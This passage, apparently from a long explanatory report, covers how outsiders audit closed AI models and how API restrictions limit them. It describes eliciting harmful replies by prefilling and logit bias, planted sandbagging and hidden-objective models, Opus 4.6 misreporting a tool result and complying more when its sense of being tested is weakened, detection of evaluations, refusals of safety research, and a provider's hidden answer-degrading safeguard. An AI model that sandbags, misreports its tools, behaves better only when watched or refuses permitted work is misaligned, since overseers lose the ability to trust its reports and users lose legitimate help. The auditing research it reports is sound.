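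A reply that lists the same two ingredients in the opposite order is just as dangerous and has its own probability. If 1,000 wordings each have a probability of one in a billion, the behaviour has a total probability of one in a million. A model can therefore be dangerous even when the score for one wording is low, though a high score is enough to show that it is dangerous.

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the dangerous reply can depend on the chain of thought. It might be 1% after one chain and practically zero after another, so the researcher has to sample many chains and average the results to estimate the overall probability. This still takes far fewer samples than generating answers until the reply appears, unless the reply depends on a chain that is itself very rare.

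### What an API has to allow

APIs that return log-probabilities usually do so only for text the model has just written, but scoring needs the probabilities of text the researcher supplies. OpenAI's older API could return these if a customer combined the log-probability option with "echo", which repeats the prompt in the output. In 2023, before the extraction paper came out, OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two options. Carlini and colleagues mention this change as an example of a defence.

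A researcher could still score a reply one token at a time on an API that offers prefilling, log-probabilities and logit bias. To score the fourth token, the researcher prefills the first three and looks for the fourth among the likeliest candidates. If it isn't listed, a logit bias can raise it into the list, and the formula from the extraction attack recovers its original probability. Removing any one of the three features would limit or stop this method. A rule against using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request would only make extraction more expensive, but it would prevent researchers from scoring unlikely tokens this way.

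Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied whether AI agents rely on information they shouldn't trust. In one example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, while an old memory and an unverified note name other recipients. The agent may use the right address but still have come close to using a wrong one, which scoring can detect and ordinary testing can't.

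Across 450 such tasks, the researchers changed the label on a piece of conflicting information from trusted to untrusted without changing the wording of the information. This changed the model's action in only 5.4% of cases. Conflicting information lowered the correct action's score by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when it was labelled trusted, and by 1.10 when it was labelled untrusted. The untrusted label reduced the information's influence on the models but didn't eliminate it, and a test that recorded only actions would mostly have missed this.

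Liao and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models. These included scoring every combination of eight pieces of context in each task, more than 115,000 prompts per model. For OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they had to substitute a test in which the model picks from fixed options. This test separated strong from weak cases only on GPT-4o mini.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

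Testers can also use probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of realistic size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, did this by looking at how much worse the worst result gets as a test gets larger.

A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests and much larger for a few. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

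As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 460 replies and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who saw no dangerous replies in testing could therefore expect some after release.

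The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all test sizes was larger, at a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

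In most of these experiments, the researchers scored one fixed reply. In a second version, they supplied the start of the reply and scored only the key word that followed, such as the name of an ingredient. This gives higher probabilities, which are easier to work with, but the results apply to a real attack only if the attacker can also prefill the reply. In a third version, they used no token probabilities and instead sampled 100 replies to each request, or 500 where the behaviour was very rare. They did this for 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for a total of at least a million replies. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5.

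An outside group with enough money could run the sampled version through an ordinary API. However, 100 replies are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so, unlike scoring, this version only works if the worst requests in the test already succeed fairly often.

Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers adapt their requests to the model, or when real users ask different things from testers. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of requests that a popular model receives. These gaps limit what anyone, including Anthropic, can conclude from the method, but outsiders can't use the score-based version on Claude at all.

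| Method | Requests for a one-in-a-million reply | What the researcher needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | About 3 million for a 95% chance of one sighting | Ordinary API access | Cost |
| Scoring a supplied reply | One, if the model doesn't reason first | Probabilities for supplied text | Covers one wording |
| Scoring token by token | At least one per token | Prefilling and log-probabilities; logit bias for unlikely tokens | Depends on several restricted features |
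| Forecasting from samples | Can't measure one directly; uses 100 or more replies to each of many requests | Ordinary API access | Extrapolates, and misses low probabilities |

### Fixed sampling settings

Anthropic began to narrow its sampling controls in August 2025 with Opus 4.1, which did not allow a request to set both temperature and top-p, according to that month's *Release Notes*. Newer models, starting with Opus 4.7 (released on 16 April 2026), return an error if a customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens) to anything but the default. In August 2026 Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main methods of its Python software development kit.

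The release notes give no reason. According to AI Beat (2026), a blog, Anthropic's rationale was that the settings were a poor way to control output and that prompting is more reliable. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), another blog post, adds that Anthropic said a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Neither reason concerns safety. Anthropic has been more willing to mention misuse when discussing prefilling, which the Opus 4.6 system card calls "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

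Two other motives are possible, though Anthropic hasn't claimed either. Carlini and colleagues warned that users with free control over temperature and top-k could recover logits through a series of requests, so fixing these settings closes a route to extraction. Fixed settings may also help with watermarking, which marks text as machine-made, often by influencing which tokens the model picks. In November 2026 Anthropic extended its text watermark to Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts the settings, and noted that text written with non-default values might not carry the mark. But Anthropic dropped the settings with Opus 4.7 months before it announced watermarks on its models, so more reliable watermarking may be a side benefit.

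Researchers mostly used a temperature of zero to make tests repeatable. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt usually gets the same answer. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, it outputs "yes" nearly every time at a temperature of zero, so one request is enough to record its answer. The answer varies at the default setting, and a researcher needs about 370 requests to estimate the 60% to within 5 percentage points.

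Repeated sampling gives a better result than a single answer at temperature zero, which doesn't show that the model would often say "no" to real users. Losing access to temperature zero therefore mainly adds expense here, and nearly all of that expense would disappear if the API returned log-probabilities. Temperature zero is harder to replace for debugging. A researcher testing whether one changed word altered a long agent run wants everything else to stay the same, but at the default temperature, two runs with identical prompts can diverge within a few tokens.

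Temperatures above 1 make unlikely replies more common, which can help a researcher find strange behaviour with fewer samples. For instance, if a token's logit is 8 below that of its only competitor, its probability is about 0.03% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 2. But Claude's API never accepted a temperature above the default of 1, so Anthropic's change did not remove this option.

### Compulsory thinking

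Anthropic has also removed or limited the option to make Claude answer without thinking first.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Can the customer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes, unless effort is above "high" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Only the thinking before it starts work, and only at "high" effort or below |
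| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | No |

Effort is a setting that adjusts how much work a model puts into an answer. For models that always think, Anthropic offers it as the way to control how deeply they think.

Requiring a model to think may make it safer. While auditing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that turning off extended thinking or setting effort to low made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The finding came from an open-ended investigation of about 50 rounds. In each round, Anthropic launched 20 auditor agents, collected their findings, and had a model suggest new directions. The system card gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

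Thinking did not guarantee safety either. The same investigation found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions on making controlled drugs but sometimes answered when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. In one case it identified the product as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance.

If newer models share the weakness, removing the switch prevents customers from putting the model in its less careful state. It also removes an option that ordinary customers used to get faster, cheaper responses. Anthropic doesn't cite safety as the reason for the change in its release notes. Removing the switch only partly fixes the weakness, because customers can still lower the effort setting.

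Without a switch for thinking, outside testers can't send the same harmful requests with thinking on and off and compare the refusals, which would show how much the model's good behaviour depends on reasoning first. They also can't test what the model can do without writing its reasoning down. A model that can carry out a dangerous task that way could do so without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

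Testing models with thinking switched off may still be useful even though customers can no longer switch it off. The models with compulsory thinking use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much reasoning a request needs. A harmful request that looks easy might get very little reasoning, which could leave the model close to having thinking switched off. Nobody outside Anthropic can set that state deliberately to test it. Anthropic's own auditor could set the thinking budget when it tested Opus 4.6.

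Researchers can partly work around the lack of a thinking switch. Since May 2026 the API has reported how many tokens each reply spent on thinking, so they can sort replies by that number and compare refusal rates. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests when it barely thinks and 1% when it thinks at length. The lack of thinking may have caused the difference, or the model may both think less about requests that seem innocent and comply with them more often. A switch would let researchers tell these explanations apart because they, rather than the model, would decide which requests get thought.

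### Forced tool calls

Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that force the model to use a tool, so the model now decides whether to call one. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs instead, or strict tool use, which guarantees the right format for any call the model makes. Anthropic doesn't explain the change in its release notes, and no obvious kind of misuse depends on forcing a tool call.

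In experiments on agents, forcing a tool call makes every trial end in an action that the researcher can count. Suppose a model discovers fraud at a simulated company and has two tools, one that reports it to a regulator and one that files the documents and moves on. In 1,000 trials without forcing, the model might report the fraud 300 times, file the documents 300 times, and write a paragraph of advice 400 times. The reporting rate is 30% of all trials, or 50% of those with an action. If the researcher had forced a choice, the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on which tool the model used in the other 400 trials.

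Structured outputs can restore the forced choice by making the model name one of the two actions. Naming an action isn't quite the same as taking it, particularly if the model behaves differently when it believes its actions have real effects. But a forced call wasn't very realistic either, because a deployed agent can usually stop and ask a person. The 400 paragraphs of advice are probably a better guide to what the model would do at a real company than forced answers would have been.

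### Comparing one model with the next

To find out whether a new model is safer than the last one, researchers have to test both under the same conditions. A study that ran Opus 4.6 at a temperature of zero with thinking off can't be repeated with the same settings on Opus 5.5, so its published figures are of little use for comparing the two. Researchers have to rerun Opus 4.6 with settings that both models accept, which they can do only until Anthropic retires it.

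Testing models at their default settings doesn't ensure equal effort, because the default is high on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but medium on Opus 5.5. If lower effort still makes harmful compliance more likely, a comparison at default settings could make Opus 5.5 look less safe than it would at equal effort, though it would correctly describe what most customers get. Setting every model to "high" is better for comparing the models themselves, but the same label may not mean the same amount of reasoning on each.

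Intermediary services can hide these differences. OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. If a researcher uses OpenRouter to send the same prompts to ten companies' models with the temperature set to zero, all of them will answer. But Opus 4.7 will still be at its default temperature, so its answers will vary more between runs, and the researcher may conclude that it is less consistent than its competitors.

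## Fine-tuning and access to a model's internals

Prefilling, sampling settings and other controls change what an outsider can send to a model or read from it, but they don't give access to the model itself. An auditor can learn different things by training the model further, reading its activations, or altering them while it runs. In one blind test, further training was the best way to expose abilities that a model was hiding. Tools that read activations have so far helped automated auditors less than well-designed prompting. But Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 shows that such tools can suggest why a model did something, which its outputs often can't.

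### Training, reading and altering a model

Auditors can use fine-tuning to check whether a model that fails at a task lacks the skill or has it but doesn't use it. If fine-tuning on a few examples is enough to fully bring out a difficult skill, the model probably had it already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it.

To read a model, an auditor records its activations. Call the list of numbers for one token at one layer h. A linear probe multiplies every number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results. If researchers trained the probe on honest and dishonest answers, a high total suggests dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites h as a sum of a few parts:

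h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, which researchers can often match to a concept such as Russia or deception. Each f measures how active its feature is, and nearly all the f values are zero at any one token.

A feature that is active while a model lies might not cause the lie. Researchers test this by altering the activations, a method called steering. They record the activations h for two contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation, and subtract one from the other to get a direction v. While the model runs, they replace h with h − αv, where α sets the strength, and see whether its behaviour changes.

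A text-only API allows neither fine-tuning nor access to a model's internals. The activations exist only on the provider's servers, and a request can't change the weights. Even log-probabilities reveal only the last layer's output.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Some companies sell fine-tuning without giving customers the model's weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to the trained version. OpenAI and Thinking Machines' Tinker service both offer fine-tuning through an API, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

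The obvious risk of offering fine-tuning is that customers will use it to remove a model's safety measures. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of them. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how today's hosted models would respond. If the method still works, it is more useful to an attacker than a prefill, because the fine-tuned model no longer refuses any later request.

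A provider can screen the uploaded examples for harmful content and test the trained model before the customer can use it. However, an auditor and an attacker might upload much the same file. To test whether a model has hidden knowledge of a dangerous procedure, the auditor may have to train it on a correct description of that procedure. Testing for a tendency to deceive may take hundreds of examples of deception. Since screening the file alone can't distinguish an auditor from an attacker, a provider that wants to allow such audits has to know who the customer is.

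### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits partly because failures are harder to find without access to a model's internals. An auditor with the weights can compute how a small change to the input would affect the output and follow these gradients towards a failure, instead of guessing which inputs will make the model fail. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a backdoor without anyone having to find its trigger. Casper and colleagues argue that these methods are worth using even on a system that the company will only ever offer as a black box.

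They also argue that internal evidence can count against the existence of a fault, whereas black-box tests can only fail to find one. For example, if a classifier can't determine from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but the example is optimistic. A capable model will almost certainly represent something so obvious about a user, whether or not it panders, and a classifier that finds nothing may just be a poor classifier.

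Cen and Alur ask instead what kind of evidence shows how the deployed system behaves. They rule out relying on the training data, training procedure or model architecture alone, because developers can use the same ones and end up with very different models. They therefore treat querying the trained model as the minimum for an audit.

Cen and Alur also say that querying exposes few trade secrets, lets auditors test situations that haven't arisen yet, and requires less technical skill than inspecting the model. They accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

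One of their arguments is now weaker because recent models can often tell a test from real use. They point out that human recruiters can misreport their preferences during an audit, and claim that a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Anthropic reports that when UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of its test interactions. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, collecting more test answers won't show how it behaves in real use.

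### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested several kinds of access by setting one team of researchers against another. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which made it possible to confirm that they could still do well. The other three performed normally. The red team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

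The blue team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours it could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train each model on up to 16 answers from a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

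Training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters little to someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the restored score is the one they need.

But the demonstration had to come from the same test. Training the models on other tasks didn't work, nor did training them not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without having been trained to.

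The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the red team's double negatives caused false alarms, and the blue team struggled to tell which readings to trust. Internal access therefore gave the blue team some useful evidence, but not enough to win. Five models and one blue team are too few to give reliable detection rates.

### Finding models that conceal knowledge

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, studied a harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know what subject a model is hiding. They made models feign ignorance of topics such as athletes or wars, then asked them for short stories about other things. They trained a classifier to distinguish these stories from ones written by honest models.

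The classifier was right about 98% of the time when the researchers had trained the concealment into the model's weights. This training made the stories more repetitive and less fluent, which revealed the concealment. When a prompt told the model to conceal the topic, accuracy dropped to about 63%. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even though it had been given examples from the same model it was judging.

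Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors should get open weights, but they didn't test any method that uses weights. Their results support the more modest demand that auditors control the model's entire input, which would let them leave out any hidden prompt. A provider could allow this on its own servers without releasing anything, though auditors would need some way to confirm that the provider hadn't added a prompt of its own.

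### Finding hidden habits

Many audits focus more on what a model tends to do than on its hidden abilities. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, and three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. A team that knows the objective can't be tested on the same model again, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it far more models to audit.

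Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 habits, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each habit by training on either example conversations or documents that described the habit. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The investigator could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the habit, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

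| Investigator's tools | Success rate | Available on the newest Claude models' public API |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | Yes |
| Chat and prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% | No |
| Chat and making the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% | No |
| Chat and making the model continue plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% | No |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | No |

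The three best tools all count as black-box methods, and none needs the model's weights or activations. This seems to support Cen and Alur, but the newest Claude models reject prefills, and their API always returns an assistant's reply, so customers can't make them write a user's message or continue a bare document. Those customers have the same access as the investigator with chat only. If the results carry over, the features the API no longer permits are more useful to this kind of auditor than access to activations would be.

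The extra tools helped only when a second model generated many different inputs for them. When the investigator had to use the same three techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that use a model's internals had uneven results. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their habits from documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One model in this group was sceptical of AI regulation only when users raised specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. It succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with varied prompts.

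Internal tools made the investigator, Haiku 4.5, slightly worse on average at auditing the models trained more strongly against confessing. Extra information can't hurt an investigator who can tell when to ignore it, so this result is better evidence of Haiku 4.5's limits than of the information's value. For instance, steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following them up. More patient people, or a stronger investigator, might do better with the same tools.

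The hardest models to audit were those that had learned their habits from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 percentage points, which should worry both sides of the argument.

### Training a small part of the model

Kane and colleagues trained models like these on obvious examples of a bad behaviour and measured how readily they picked it up. A model that already behaves that way in some unknown situation should need only a little training to do it everywhere, less than a model that has to learn the behaviour from scratch.

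If training can change too much of the model, both kinds learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. Kane and colleagues therefore limit how much can change. They use LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two have about 131,000 entries between them. Kane and colleagues then pick a random share p of those entries and train only these. If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this training, their measure is

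R = e(p) / e(100%)

A value near 1 means that training a small share was almost as effective as training everything.

The first experiment used five models built to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody was checking the replies, and five matching models that behaved well throughout. Ten attacks, half of them based on prefilling, failed to distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished the models in all five pairs.

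The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the entries trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

For seven of the AuditBench habits, Kane and colleagues could also tell a model with the habit from an unmodified one, using smaller versions of the models in the hardest group. This result isn't comparable to the 22.2% success rate, because the AI investigator started without any idea of the habit, while Kane and colleagues trained on examples chosen to resemble it and picked models that showed their habits clearly. An auditor can use limited training to test for a suspected habit, but still needs another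 method to work out which habit to suspect.

The paper acknowledges that it doesn't report rates of false alarms or missed habits or compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and that the method can't reveal which situations trigger a habit. Without a false-alarm rate, a positive result is hard to interpret. If the rate were 5%, an auditor who tested a model for 200 habits it didn't have would wrongly detect about ten.

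The right share to train also varies. It was mostly 3% to 10% in the first experiment and 10% to 20% for the AuditBench models. The paper gives two figures for signs of emotional distress in Google's Gemma 3, 15% to 25% in one place and 5% in another. An auditor therefore has to try several values and compare the results with a model or behaviour known to be clean.

The method currently requires access to the model's weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their fine-tuning APIs to support it, which would mainly mean letting customers set the share of entries to train. All the experiments together took about 541 hours on a single graphics processor, so cost would not be much of an obstacle.

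### What Anthropic saw inside Opus 4.6

Anthropic has full access to its own models and used that access before releasing Opus 4.6. Its automated audit had found that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to mislead.

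An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's next token, showed two processes competing to determine the number the model reported. One took 492 from the tool's result. The other used an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question, and this process determined the output. The model therefore seems to have misreported the result because it relied on its own earlier arithmetic, which is more benign than a plan to deceive.

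Deception features became active after the model wrote 491. Anthropic's activation oracle, made from an early version of Opus 4.6, described the next token as part of a deceptive response. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote questions like "are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive, but recognised afterwards that its statement was misleading and left it uncorrected.

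Anthropic also steered the model to weaken its internal representation of being tested. It used four directions linked to this and compared them with random ones, since any steering might change behaviour. One direction, the contrast between a test and a conversation, made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Its rate of bad behaviour rose above the normal rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that for Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail and sabotage, the rate stayed near zero.

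This suggests that ordinary tests make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that the model detects misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the steering would have removed a safeguard that normally works.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. To estimate how often the model suspected a test without mentioning it, Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Even if the oracle wrongly mentioned one for only 5% of tokens, 92% of transcripts would count (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The rate fell when Anthropic steered the model, so it probably reflects something real, but the high rate before steering is hard to interpret.

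| Finding | Evidence from inside the model | What an API customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports a tool's result | Attribution graph, features, activation oracle | Whether and how often it happens |
| Early version answered some English messages in another language | Oracle and features showed the guessed language well before the reply | Nothing about that version, which Anthropic didn't release |
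| Refuses some harmless AI safety research | Features for harmful requests were active while the model read the prompt | How often it refuses |
| Behaves worse with its sense of being tested weakened | Steering | Whether more realistic prompts change its behaviour |

Outsiders can therefore check much of what the released model does but very little of Anthropic's explanation for it. Even a clever experiment may not distinguish between explanations. For example, a customer could show that Opus 4.6 misreports a tool's result only when it can work out the answer beforehand. This would fit Anthropic's explanation, but it would also fit intentional deception, because a model that intended to deceive would need an answer to substitute.

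Outside researchers can measure how often a model refuses safety research tasks, because this doesn't require access to its internals. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 14% on its own set of tasks, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. UK AISI used different tasks and also found a drop, from about 60% to 26%.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers outside the large companies use open-weight models for nearly all their experiments on model internals. These models work well for developing methods because researchers can train a habit into one and know what an audit should find, and anyone can repeat the work. Some results also carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

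Specific behaviours carry over less easily from one model to another. Gemma 3 often expresses distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen 3 and OLMo 3.1, two open models of similar size, do not. Someone who studied only Qwen would have had no reason to expect this behaviour in Gemma.

Success rates on smaller models are also a poor guide to larger ones. Ashok and colleagues could sometimes detect prompted concealment in models with about 8 billion parameters, but not in one with 70 billion. Kane and colleagues tested limited training on models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. Limited training might work just as well on a much larger model, but if that model can learn anything from a few examples, the training might teach it new habits as quickly as it reveals old ones.

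A planted habit may also be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations, whereas ordinary training might spread a bad habit more widely. Their results changed sharply with the training method, even though all the models in the main experiment came from the same Llama model. Nobody knows which method best imitates how a frontier model would acquire a hidden habit.

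The tools have to fit the model they are used on. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder and activation oracle on particular snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that they still worked on later ones. An outsider can train the same kinds of tools on Llama or Qwen, but can't apply them to Claude without access to Claude's activations.

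## Safety classifiers and undisclosed changes to answers

A safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and replies, may block a closed model's answer, and another model may answer instead. Outside testers usually treat every reply as coming from the model they are testing, but they can allow for these changes if the API reports them. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that would weaken its answers on one subject without notice to the customer, so testers could not have allowed for it. Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days.

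### How blocked questions change a score

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 exam questions and a classifier blocks 20 of them. The model gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its score is 75% if the researcher excludes the blocked questions and 60% if the researcher counts them as wrong.

| What happens to the 20 questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher counts them as wrong | 60 of 100 | 60% |
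| The researcher leaves them out | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| A weaker model answers them and gets 10 right | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| The provider weakens the answers instead of blocking them, and the model gets 5 right | 65 of 100 | 65% |

The 60% score measures what a customer gets if no other model answers the blocked questions. The 75% score covers only the questions that the classifier lets through. Because classifiers select by subject, the blocked questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Without the classifier, the model might score anywhere from 60% to 80%. If a rival model with no classifier scores 70%, the researcher can rank either model first by choosing which of the two scores to report.

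With weakened answers, the researcher sees 100 ordinary replies and has no reason to think that the 65% needs correcting.

Blocking requests can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests, the classifier blocks 20, and the model complies with 8 of the other 80. The product complied with 8% of the requests, but without the classifier the model might have complied with up to 28%, particularly if the blocked requests were the most persuasive ones. The higher figure matters for estimating what would happen if an attacker got past the classifier.

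When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request before the model has written anything, the API reports a successful request and returns no text, according to Anthropic's guide to refusals. A script that only searches replies for harmful content would wrongly count the empty reply as good behaviour by the model.

### When another model answers

If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat apps, the latest Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. On the API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have asked for a fallback model.

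Anthropic's cybersecurity results show how much a fallback can change a test. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the two models reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers sent the work to Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable 5's hacking skills with the fallback on would mostly have measured Opus 4.8's.

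The API names the model that produced each reply, so a careful tester can separate the two models' replies. Long conversations need extra care because, for about an hour after a fallback, the API usually sends later turns to the fallback model without trying the original one. Those turns don't carry the usual handover marker. A researcher studying whether Fable 5 becomes more compliant over 20 turns could end up with three turns from Fable 5 and 17 from Opus 4.8.

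A single reply can also come from two models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have been able to stop a reply while the API is still sending it. If the customer is streaming the reply (receiving it piece by piece) and has a fallback model, that model continues from the text the first had written, much as it would continue a prefill. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again from the request. The answer to the same question can therefore depend on whether streaming is on, although that looks like a purely technical setting.

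### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its 319-page system card described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, all of which would notify the user when they intervened. It also described a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", which includes building training pipelines for large language models, distributing that training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

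According to the original paragraph, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. Anthropic would instead limit how useful Fable 5's answers were, by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. The provider would have been sandbagging the model, and to a customer, Fable 5 would have seemed not very good at the task.

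Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations sent all the affected requests and each had an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are.

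Anthropic's main reason was that Claude might speed up AI development as a whole. In particular, it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier would also stop the people most willing to break them. A spokesperson later gave a national security reason, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

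These reasons support a restriction, but they don't explain why Anthropic hid it. Anthropic explained that later, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can keep rewording a request until it gets past a visible safeguard, so the company has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time. An invisible one gives attackers no such feedback, so by its account Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, block very little harmless work, and release the model sooner.

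### The objections and the reversal

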